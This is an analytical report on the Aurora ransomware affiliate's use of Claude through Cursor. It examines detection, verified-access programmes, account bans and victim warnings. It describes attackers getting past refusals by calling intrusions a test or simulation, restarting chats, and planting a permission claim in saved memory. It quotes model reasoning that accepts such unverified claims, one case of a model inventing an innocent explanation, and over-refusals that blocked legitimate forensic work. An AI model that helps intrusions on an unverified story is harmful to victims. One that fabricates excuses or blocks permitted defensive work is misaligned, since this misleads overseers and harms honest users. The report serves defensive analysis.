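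The result on lateral movement is weaker than it looks because, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, their scoring gives the highest weight to activities such as lateral movement and credential theft. Accounts that did these things were therefore bound to score higher. To check for this kind of circularity, they repeated the analysis excluding technical skill, but they reported no such check for lateral movement. Regardless of the score, few of the banned accounts used Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network, and that work brings an attacker closer to doing harm than writing malware does.

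The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers note that better detection may explain part of the increase. It is hard to judge from the study how well Anthropic's detectors work, because it includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in detail. The study gives no estimate of how many attackers got away or how many honest users Anthropic flagged by mistake.

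By these criteria, Aurora should have stood out. Its hackers used Claude inside victims' networks to find passwords and gain control of accounts, the sort of activity that was rare in the study and scored highest. But 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, where Anthropic deals with the user directly. The study therefore helps identify what to look for, but provides much less evidence of how easily Anthropic can detect it when people use Claude through another company's product.

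### Why most alarms are false

Criminals are a tiny minority of users, so most of the people flagged by even an accurate detector are honest. Neither company publishes its error rates, and the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a service has one million accounts, 100 of them criminal. Its detector catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 criminals and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest users. The share of flags that are right is

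90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

A reviewer who spent an hour on each flag and worked 40 hours a week would need about 27 weeks to check them all. If the company automatically banned everyone it flagged, it would lock out eleven honest customers for every criminal.

The example assumes that the detector judges each account once. If it scores every message instead, an honest user is much more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A busy programmer using a coding agent reaches 1,000 quickly, because the agent sends a new request after each command.

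A second check helps more if it doesn't repeat the first detector's mistakes. Suppose it examines only the flagged accounts, confirms 90% of the criminals and, on average, wrongly confirms 5% of honest users. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, most of the remaining flags are correct. But if it tends to misjudge the same users, and so wrongly confirms half of the honest users already flagged, it helps little.

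| Stage | Criminals flagged | Honest users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | About 1,000 | About 8% |
| Second check, independent errors | 81 | About 50 | About 62% |
| Second check, shared errors | 81 | About 500 | About 14% |

The last row is closer to what happens when both checks run on the same chats. Many of the honest people whom a cyber classifier flags are penetration testers, malware analysts and students on security courses. Their work resembles an attack, so the next classifier flags it too. Adding a check also doesn't catch the ten criminals the first detector missed, and it lets nine more through.

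Checks are more independent when they use different evidence. Cursor has payment and login records, and Anthropic has probes that read Claude's activations. An account that looked suspicious in both the records and the probe results would deserve much more attention than one flagged by two text filters. But to combine this evidence, the companies would need a common user ID and a routine for sharing their findings.

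### Changes since June 2026

Anthropic has changed its detection several times since the spring. It has not presented any of the changes below as a response to Aurora, and several of them came before the Reuters story.

On 3 June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was expanding its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. It was also developing signals for behaviour that the MITRE catalogue does not cover well, such as an agent carrying out many steps alone or choosing where in a network to go next. Such signals would suit a case like Aurora's, though Anthropic had not announced a finished system.

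Anthropic extended the mandatory 30-day retention to Fable 5.1 on 31 August and to Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with the matching Mythos models. It has also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control while automatic monitoring continues. Anthropic planned to introduce this in stages from the autumn.

On 6 October, Anthropic revised its programme for verified security professionals, whose members face fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires members, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, to let the company retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

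Cursor has adjusted its product to these rules. It says that if a customer has Privacy Mode on, requests to the Fable models fail until an administrator accepts Anthropic's retention terms. When a Fable request triggers one of the model's security guardrails, Cursor automatically sends it to Claude Opus so that the user can keep working. Opus has its own safeguards, so the switch doesn't necessarily let the user get around them. But the user may notice little, and the event helps catch criminals only if somebody records it and counts how often it happens.

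These changes protect the newest models best, because a criminal could avoid the mandatory retention by choosing an older Claude model or another company's model in Cursor.

### Twenty-eight sessions in six weeks

The 28 sessions Gambit recovered averaged about two every three days, a modest amount for a coding agent, so nobody would have picked the hackers out by volume. But the sessions contained hundreds of malicious operations and several refusals followed by new attempts. A system that could link the sessions and read them would have had plenty of evidence. If the hackers used several accounts, each account would have shown less of it.

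Gambit and CloudSEK avoided these problems because they found the chats together on the exposed server, with little doubt about what the user was doing. Cursor and Anthropic would have had to find the same sessions among those of all their honest users, possibly without stored text. Anthropic may also not have known which sessions belonged together.

Outsiders made the case public, but the companies may still have noticed it. A classifier may have flagged some of the sessions in April or May, and a reviewer may even have looked at them. The agent was still answering in the last recovered chat, and Sophos found signs of Cursor use in late August, so neither company seems to have permanently stopped the hackers from using Cursor by then. This is equally consistent with a detector that never flagged the sessions and with a flag that nobody read among many false ones.

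## Telling an authorised security test from a crime

Aurora's hackers told Cursor's agent that their break-ins were part of a simulation, and it mostly carried on as if that were true. It refused only a handful of requests as harmful or illegal. Eyal Sela of Gambit told Reuters that the hacker almost always got round a refusal by opening a new chat and stressing that the work was a test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was running in a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts, so the logs contain its reasoning about the claim. "This is a test environment, so it is legal," it wrote in a passage that Claims Journal published. That reasoning confuses a test environment with a security test. A test environment is a copy of a system that a company builds for experiments. A security test often takes place on a company's live network, and the owner's permission makes it legal. The agent had only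 the hacker's claim that it was in a test environment, and it took the word "test" to mean that the work was legal.

Gambit took the passage as evidence that the cover story was overriding the model's safeguards in real time. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but here it fits the rest of the logs, in which refused work usually went ahead once the hacker had started again and repeated the claim. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* cited Max Gannon of the security firm Cofense, who said that a convincing story can undermine safeguards aimed at malicious keywords. Judging by the published excerpts, a simple story was enough for these hackers.

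### Why the claim is hard to check

Penetration testers make the same requests as criminals because their job is to do what a criminal would do. They often start with a login the client gave them, to find out how far an intruder could get with a stolen one. So Aurora's habit of starting with working credentials would not have looked odd.

The limits the hackers set, such as forbidding the agent to lock users out of their accounts, would not distinguish the attack from an authorised test. A tester sets such limits to keep the client's business running, while a ransomware affiliate probably sets them because locking many accounts would alert the victim.

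An authorised security test differs from a crime in having a contract that names the systems to be tested and the dates. The model has no access to that contract. A user could paste one into the chat, but the model cannot check with the client that it is genuine.

Starting a new chat makes this worse, because the model usually has no record of the earlier refusal. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and each new chat is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

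1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes one half at the seventh attempt and 90% at the twenty-second. Real attempts are not independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time. But Aurora's hackers also pressed their claim harder after a refusal, which should have improved their odds.

### What other attackers' logs show

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, found the same weakness in logs from many other users. It published its study in early August 2026, about three weeks before the Aurora reports. Talos collected the prompt histories that Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini leave on users' computers. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

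Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission and the model complied, whichever company had made it. It found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Users often claimed to own the target, and in many cases that was enough, without verification. Calling the work a bug bounty or a hacking competition also often worked. One Chinese-speaking user described the work as a competition while an agent helped them reach recordings from what seemed to be live surveillance-camera services. Another user wrote a claim of permission into the assistant's saved memory, so that every later session began with it.

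The closest parallel to the Aurora reasoning comes from a bulk email operation. Its operator asked the model about the legality of mailing tens of millions of people. The model objected that people on one of the lists had never signed up for the service and that the messages came close to phishing. When the operator claimed that these people were former users, the model dropped the objection and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for the names of the mailing lists, which pointed to other companies' customers. In both cases the model reasoned from an unverified claim as if it were fact.

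Models did resist at times. When an apparent novice asked for tests of a company's systems, the model demanded the address of a bug bounty programme or a written scope before it would go on. Some of this resistance gave way when the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. In other cases it came too late or sent the user elsewhere:

- A user who claimed to be testing defences on a home network got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only when nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions turned up in the conversation.
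- A user who wanted to find flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram met firm resistance and switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work.

Talos found that most attackers got what they wanted, but it did not publish an overall refusal rate. Its sample consists of people careless enough to leave their files exposed. More careful attackers might be better at getting past safeguards, or might avoid commercial models. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little evidence. Because Talos mostly did not name the model in each case, the study cannot show which company's safeguards worked best.

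Some people in the sample were probably honest. One had given the agent a list of permitted targets and forbidden techniques for a private bug bounty, and Talos judged the work legitimate. Talos could not decide whether a Brazilian Portuguese speaker with 64 sessions was also doing legitimate work. That user had supplied a report attributed to a security company and worked on a staging site, a copy for trying out changes. But the user also had the agent try passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target. The model treated this user inconsistently. It asked for written authorisation before running one exploit, but helped with password attacks elsewhere after a short claim of ownership. A model in the middle of one chat has little chance of settling a question that analysts could not settle with all 64 sessions.

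### Stricter safeguards on newer models

The simplest remedy is to refuse more often, and Anthropic has moved in that direction since Sonnet 4.5. The only obstacle in the Aurora logs is the model's refusal, which depends on whether the user's claim of authorisation is convincing. Anthropic's newer models have real-time blocking, which can stop a request even when that claim is convincing.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes these blocks for approved users, so the list of models it covers gives a rough idea of which models have them. The programme first covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In October Anthropic extended it to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither list includes Sonnet 4.5.

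Ordinary users of the newer models can still review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. Anthropic warns that they may be blocked if they try to validate exploits or run penetration tests, even authorised ones. Much of what Aurora's hackers asked for falls into that second group, so they would probably have had more trouble with a recent Opus model.

There is little public evidence of how much more trouble the stricter safeguards cause. A Cursor support reply in the forum thread *Request blocked by Anthropic* called the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 "noticeably stricter" than those on 4.6. In its September misuse report, Anthropic reported finding malicious cyber activity on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, and it pointed to the extra safeguards on Mythos. That finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and the first of the Fable and Mythos models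 joined its Covered Models list in June, when most of the period under review had passed.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Cisco had tested 15 proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range rose to between 7.9% and 88.3%, and the ranking of the models changed.

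These ranges cover models from five companies, so they do not measure the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and later Claude models. They also leave out the method that worked for Aurora, whose hackers got past refusals by starting again. That is more like making many single attempts than persisting in one long chat.

### Complaints from legitimate users

Stricter safeguards also block honest people. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers could no longer use Claude Code for work that had gone through days earlier. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. In June, a developer of security software complained in the Cursor forum thread *Cyber blocks* that Opus 4.8 had become practically unusable in Cursor because most prompts were blocked.

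The blocks also affect people outside security. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a user reported getting them without changing anything about their work. The person replying guessed it was a false positive and suggested asking Anthropic. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, Cursor explained that the filter examines the whole chat and the codebase, so a harmless message can trigger it.

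Cursor's support staff also suggested switching to Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Composer 2 or Gemini 3 Pro, which is sensible advice for a legitimate programmer but just as easy for a criminal to follow.

Wrongly refusing a request can do harm in an emergency. In September, Cisco Talos used the term "safety penalty" for the way safeguards block defensive work. Its example was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July. Such data can be full of an attacker's commands and malicious code, so a request to examine it may look like an attack. Safeguards may block an honest investigator even though, as Talos had reported a month earlier, most attackers got past them with a simple lie.

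Anthropic tells even users approved through its verification programme to expect some refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines the system. In an approval letter of 2 September, posted by Fintable (2026), it invited users to report suspected false positives through a form and promised to review the specific block. It mainly advises professionals without approval to apply.

### Asking for proof

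A model can also request evidence of authorisation before it helps, as some did in the Talos logs. An honest tester can easily provide this, because a properly run test has a written scope. The request stops users who are unwilling to make one up, and a forged document could later help investigators show that the user knew the work was illegal.

But a model can check very little of what it receives. An agent with web access could compare a bug bounty programme's public rules with the target. A private contract to test a company's internal network usually has no public page, and Aurora's hackers were working inside such networks. They could have forged a letter of authorisation for each victim in a few minutes, perhaps with another AI model's help.

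Even a real bug bounty record does not prove good intentions. In its September report, Anthropic described an attacker it suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group. The attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies, but had also broken into and extorted both.

### Remembering refusals

Carrying refusals over from one chat to the next would directly address the trick that worked for Aurora. A user who is refused help with an intrusion and returns a minute later with the same request and a firmer claim of permission deserves more suspicion the second time. Cursor could keep a simple count of refusals for each account without storing anyone's code.

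Keeping a record of refusals would hurt people whom the model refused by mistake. A security developer wrongly blocked several times in a morning would look more suspicious each time, and a system that became stricter in response would soon lock out the users who already complain most. A criminal could also escape the record by opening another account. For now, memory can also help an attacker, as it did for the user in the Talos study who saved a claim of permission.

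OpenAI applies a version of this idea to whole accounts. In its developer guide, it says it may temporarily withdraw access to some models when suspicious cyber activity passes set thresholds. If a product sends OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, so a company such as Cursor has a strong reason to send them. Because the decision rests on a pattern of activity, a persuasive story in one chat should matter less.

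### Verifying the person

In verified-access programmes, the provider makes part of the decision outside the chat, by checking who a customer is in advance and then relaxing certain blocks for them. The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares this with the checks banks run on their customers. A bank learns what normal activity looks like for each customer and watches the riskier ones more closely.

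Anthropic launched its programme in mid-April 2026, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and added further levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Both companies reserve the most sensitive work for organisations.

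| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review in collaboration with the US government |
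| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments | Organisations |

Aurora's hackers were doing the kind of work that Anthropic covers under Red Team Access. A penetration testing firm can apply for this tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

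Anthropic checks the applicant's identity and record, but the process doesn't require it to see a contract for every target, so it still largely relies on the applicant's word about each test. It also monitors approved users and can withdraw access at any time. Every tier bans extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and the letter that Fintable posted lists ransomware development as still blocked. A criminal who asks only for penetration testing and doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would not break the rule on stated intent.

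Such a criminal would still need to gain access. Setting up a front company with a year of history and certified staff takes more money and planning than telling a model that you work for a security firm, as the espionage group of 2025 did. Stealing an approved customer's access may be easier, so Anthropic requires extra sign-in protection and makes organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days. Weekly replacement would have cut short the ShinyHunters criminals' use of a stolen key. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

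These checks cause delays and paperwork for honest professionals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. AppSec Santa's account describes a faster case, with a block in the morning and approval that afternoon. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' networks needs a second approval for that service.

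Some legitimate testers may never qualify. Anthropic considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and requires individual members to have a physical security key.

Providers can also make mistakes in verification. OpenAI apologised in its troubleshooting guide for a technical error in its checks. After the error, it removed access from the affected individual accounts, and their owners had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

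### Verified access through Cursor

Cursor users had no working way to join Anthropic's programme when the Aurora chats took place. The developer who complained in *Cyber blocks* in June had already tried to apply. Anthropic told applicants who used Cursor to ask Cursor, which replied that it was working on the option and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. So in April and May an honest penetration tester with an ordinary Cursor subscription could not have verified themselves through Cursor, and the agent had only users' own claims to distinguish testers from criminals.

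The option became available soon afterwards. A copy of Cursor's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved on 26 June explains how groups within an Enterprise customer can apply. By August, Cursor listed the covered models as Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Cursor passes applications to Anthropic, which decides on them, and takes on none of the programme's obligations. It also cannot honour Privacy Mode for requests to these models while the cyber safeguards are off.

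Individual Cursor subscribers still could not take part in August, when a support reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* confirmed that only Enterprise teams could. Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access, but on its own paid plans. In July, Anthropic told people who use their own API key in a coding tool to apply directly to Anthropic, which gave some independent testers a way round the restriction. Under the October terms, outside platforms can offer Defense Access and Red Team Access but not Specialized Access.

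OpenAI has stricter terms. It does not allow approved customers to resell or embed their Daybreak access, or to extend it to another product's users. So even if OpenAI approved Cursor, Cursor could not pass that access on to its subscribers. A security team with its own approval can use Daybreak in ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API, but OpenAI does not mention Cursor in its instructions.

According to Botcrawl, when OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it said outside platforms called for caution because it has less direct visibility there into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

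## Banning accounts and keeping attackers out

No news report or company statement up to early December 2026 describes a ban on Aurora's hackers. Anthropic has banned attackers in similar cases. In the two closest cases, the attackers used Anthropic's own Claude Code, so Anthropic could close their accounts itself. Aurora's hackers used Cursor, and only Cursor could close their Cursor accounts.

### Closing one account

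Cursor could have acted alone. Its payment and login records might also have helped it recognise the hackers if they signed up again.

Anthropic's options were less precise. If Cursor attached a user ID to its requests, Anthropic could in principle have refused any request with the hackers' ID. Without an ID, it would have had to describe the suspicious sessions to Cursor and ask it to find the account. Cursor could probably have matched the session times to an account if its logs went back far enough.

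Whether Anthropic could insist on this depends on its contract with Cursor, which is not public. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes part of a similar contract. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large partners, partly to make sure that they follow its terms. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI did not say whether Cursor also had to investigate or remove users at its request. If Anthropic's contract is also custom, Anthropic's standard terms would not determine what it can demand from Cursor.

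### Cutting off Cursor as a whole

A model provider can also stop supplying Cursor altogether. OpenAI set out to do this on 28 August, the day after the Aurora story broke, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. It did not mention the attacks. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement adds stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. These protections may be aimed at SpaceX rather than at criminals among its customers, since OpenAI's complaint had been about SpaceX.

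Even after a completed cutoff, Cursor users could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own API keys. The cutoff would also have affected only a small share of Cursor use. According to Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%.

On 29 August, two days after Reuters reported that criminals had used Claude through Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote on X that the company would keep adding computing capacity for Cursor and looked forward to working with SpaceX, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026). Brown was responding to OpenAI's announcement that it would stop supplying Cursor, not to Aurora.

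Claude has remained available since then. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. Cornelißen wrote in *Cursor wird Grok Build* (2026) that other companies' models should keep working as before. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies whose models the product's terminal version now supports.

Anthropic would have a lot to lose from a break with Cursor. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* described Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Anthropic also depends on SpaceX for computing power. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

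Nothing published suggests that these ties affected how Anthropic handled Aurora, but they make it hard to believe that Anthropic would threaten to cut off Cursor over one criminal.

### What Anthropic did in 2025

The closest precedent is a data extortion campaign described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In about a month, a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish the stolen data. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

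This criminal, too, claimed to be an authorised security tester. They put the claim in a file of instructions that Claude Code reads in every session. In the simulated version of the file that Anthropic published, the user also asks for replies in Russian. That request is no reason to link the case to Aurora, though the two methods were very similar.

Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It also added a second detection method to its routine enforcement and gave partners technical indicators. It did not explain how it found the criminal or how quickly it acted.

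Less than a year later, Aurora's hackers were using Claude for much the same work, and in the recovered chats they continued for six weeks. What Anthropic learned from the first case did not stop them. The new classifier may have flagged them without anyone acting on it, or perhaps it was unfinished or worked less well on requests that came through Cursor.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days banning accounts as it identified them, while still working out how far the operation reached.

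Banning accounts one by one protects the next victim sooner than waiting until investigators understand the whole operation. But it also warns the attackers, who can move their work to accounts investigators have not yet found.

After the bans, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. It was also developing new ways to investigate attacks spread across many accounts.

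Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quoted a commentator, Chaudhry, who praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had learned of the attack. Anthropic had answered only briefly, writing that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the Chinese group sent several requests a second. An alarm based on request volume would probably have missed Aurora's hackers.

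Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two more cases that ended in bans. One involved suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, and the other involved a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about fifty organisations. In both cases, Anthropic added measures to catch related activity or further misuse by the same people, which suggests that it expected some of them to come back.

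| Case | How it came to light | What Anthropic banned | Time taken | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Not explained | Accounts linked to the operation | Not given | A new classifier begun, a second detection method, indicators shared |
| Espionage, 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | Accounts, as it identified them | Ten days | Better cyber classifiers, work on early detection |
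| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Not explained | Accounts linked to the affiliates | Not given | Measures against future misuse by the same people |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Not explained | Accounts linked to the group | Not given | Extra monitoring for related activity |
| Aurora, 2026 | Two security firms studied an exposed server | No ban reported | – | No change reported |

In its fastest known case, Aurora named a company on its leak site barely two weeks after breaking in. A ten-day investigation, like the one in the espionage case, would have had to start within days of the break-in to finish before the company was named.

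A ban also leaves the attacker with the stolen passwords and any back door already in the network. In the espionage case, Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its lasting access to other teams. Aurora's hackers released the ransomware themselves, so closing their Cursor account the day before would probably not have saved that victim.

### How banned attackers return

The simplest way for a banned attacker to return is to open a new account. In its September report, Anthropic described propagandists who used VPNs, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts to hide who they were.

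A well-funded group can open thousands of accounts. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's models on them. At the peak they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If they spread these evenly across the accounts, losing one account would have reduced their capacity by less than 0.03%. Aurora's affiliate had far fewer resources but needed only one working account.

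An attacker with a stolen API key doesn't need an account. ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack a French retail chain, probe an identity platform, and develop their own shop for stolen payment cards.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. It targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist collected keys that their owners had accidentally left in public and rotated requests among the ones that worked to blend in with the owners' traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations Anthropic tracked.

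A provider that finds a stolen key in use has to cancel it without punishing the customer, who is also a victim. Even then, the attacker may soon have another key. Anthropic described malicious programs, disguised as AI software, that stayed on victims' computers and passed on each new login after the owner reset the old one. A Russian-speaking criminal's operation switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them, so losing one key might hardly interrupt an attacker like that.

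Customers' keys also leaked from Cursor this autumn. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to its supplier Fireworks, and copied stored records of coding-agent sessions. A small number of the records still contained credentials. By Cursor's count, fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor deactivated the supplier's key, told affected customers which of their own keys to replace, and asked the services that issued them to revoke them.

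Nothing connects that theft to Aurora, but it complicates the case for keeping more data to catch criminals. The stolen records came from sessions without Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train its models on them. Such records could help an investigator recognise a banned user who comes back, but keeping them longer also increases the amount of data that can be stolen.

Resellers sell discounted access to AI models. Anthropic found that fraudulent resellers provide this access through stolen keys and logins, replacing each one when its allowance runs out. An attacker who buys from a reseller may never have had an Anthropic account for the company to close.

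Buying Claude access from a reseller is risky, even for criminals. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

A banned attacker can also switch to another company's model. Aurora's hackers added models from xAI and Moonshot even though they had not been banned. In April 2026 Gambit described an operator who used two AI platforms against nine government agencies. A ban from either platform would have left that operator with the other. Anyone can also download some models and run them on their own machines without a provider.

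### Is a ban worth the trouble?

Critics argue that bans only push attackers elsewhere. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, expects the contest between AI providers and malicious users to continue indefinitely. "This is going to be a cat-and-mouse game," he told Satter.

Anthropic's case studies support the critics in one respect, because they show that attackers increasingly keep their plans and stolen data outside the AI account. The Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic banned had saved its target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. Aurora's affiliate kept the Cursor logs and attack tools on a server. They could have given a new agent the old notes and carried on after a ban.

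The defence of bans is that they cost the attacker time and give the provider evidence. A rough calculation for Aurora suggests how much time might be worth. CloudSEK's count of more than 20 companies between April and July works out at about one every six days, and Gambit's estimate was that the agent made the hackers perhaps 30 to 50% faster. If speed was all that limited them, losing the agent for good would have cut their pace by

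1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 23% to 1 − 1/1.5 ≈ 33%

and spared about five to seven of every twenty companies. A ban that kept them away from any agent for only a week would have spared about a third of a company on average, or one company for every three such bans.

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the affiliate used the agent throughout, while CloudSEK saw it in active use only in the final weeks. They could also be too low if the agent enabled some break-ins that the affiliate could not have managed alone. Either way, one ban achieves little if the attacker can return quickly.

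An investigator who examines an account before closing it may find the payment card, login addresses and working habits that will identify the attacker's next account. Because Anthropic had studied a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, it was able to build automatic detection from the operation's patterns of behaviour after removing it.

Cursor and Anthropic would each have held part of this evidence on Aurora. If Cursor had closed the account without telling the other companies, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot would have learned nothing about the people behind it. Cursor might also have lost its own evidence, since it removes a deleted account's data within 30 days. Cursor would do better to suspend a criminal's account and preserve the records than to delete the account.

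Anthropic's descriptions of these cases do not show how many banned attackers came back or how long they stayed away. Those numbers would be better evidence of whether bans keep attackers out than any count of closed accounts. Anthropic may not know them, because an attacker who returns with someone else's key looks like a new customer, and Anthropic can't see one who moves to another company's model.

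The Russian-speaking criminal who switched keys automatically also tried and failed to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. Keeping attackers out of Cursor is harder because anyone can sign up for it, whereas few people have access to an unreleased model.

### Identity and location checks

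Stricter checks at sign-up could make bans harder to evade. If Cursor required a verified identity for each account, a banned user would need somebody else's identity to return, instead of just another email address.

Criminals already have ways to get verified accounts. The group behind the attacks on AI companies ran what Anthropic called a "fraud account factory", in which bots opened accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group used automated tools to pass the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. It also lured people to fake verification pages that passed the victims' details on to the real service. Once the victims had completed the genuine check, the criminals took over the verified session.

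The case shows that an extortion group can defeat a routine identity check when an account is valuable enough, but those checks belonged to other companies, so it does not show that Anthropic's own would fail. Researchers traced at least two ransom payments to Aurora, so the group could probably have afforded to buy a verified account. A check at sign-up would more likely have delayed its affiliate than kept them out.

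Location rules would have been easier to get round. Aurora's hackers spoke Russian but may not have been in Russia. The person running the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic also spoke Russian, and worked from Bangui, the capital. If the hackers were in Russia and Cursor had blocked connections from there, they could have connected through one of the rented servers they already used to reach their victims. There is no public information on whether they connected to Cursor this way.

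Cursor would also have had to enforce such a rule itself, because Anthropic ordinarily sees only the address of Cursor's servers.

Both kinds of check would do more good if Cursor applied them in response to an account's activity. If an account starts searching for passwords in one company's network after another, Cursor could block its access to the agent until the owner proves their identity. Most programmers would never face such a check, and a professional penetration tester could pass it after some delay. Aurora's affiliate would have had to find a false identity in the middle of an attack, and the next account might not have lasted any longer.

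## Warning the victims and reporting the incident

Stolen passwords still work after the attacker is banned, until the victim learns of the break-in and changes them. In the Aurora case, CloudSEK is the only party known to have arranged warnings. No public source describes a warning from Cursor, SpaceX or Anthropic.

### Who told whom

In a note at the start of its report, CloudSEK said it had begun notifying "the relevant national CERTs and/or the victims" before publication on 27 August. A CERT is a computer emergency response team, often a government body, that helps organisations deal with attacks. CloudSEK did not give the date of the first notice or say how many organisations it had reached. The wording "and/or" means some victims may have heard only through their national CERT, or not at all if the CERT did not pass the warning on. The note does not mention the police, Cursor or Anthropic.

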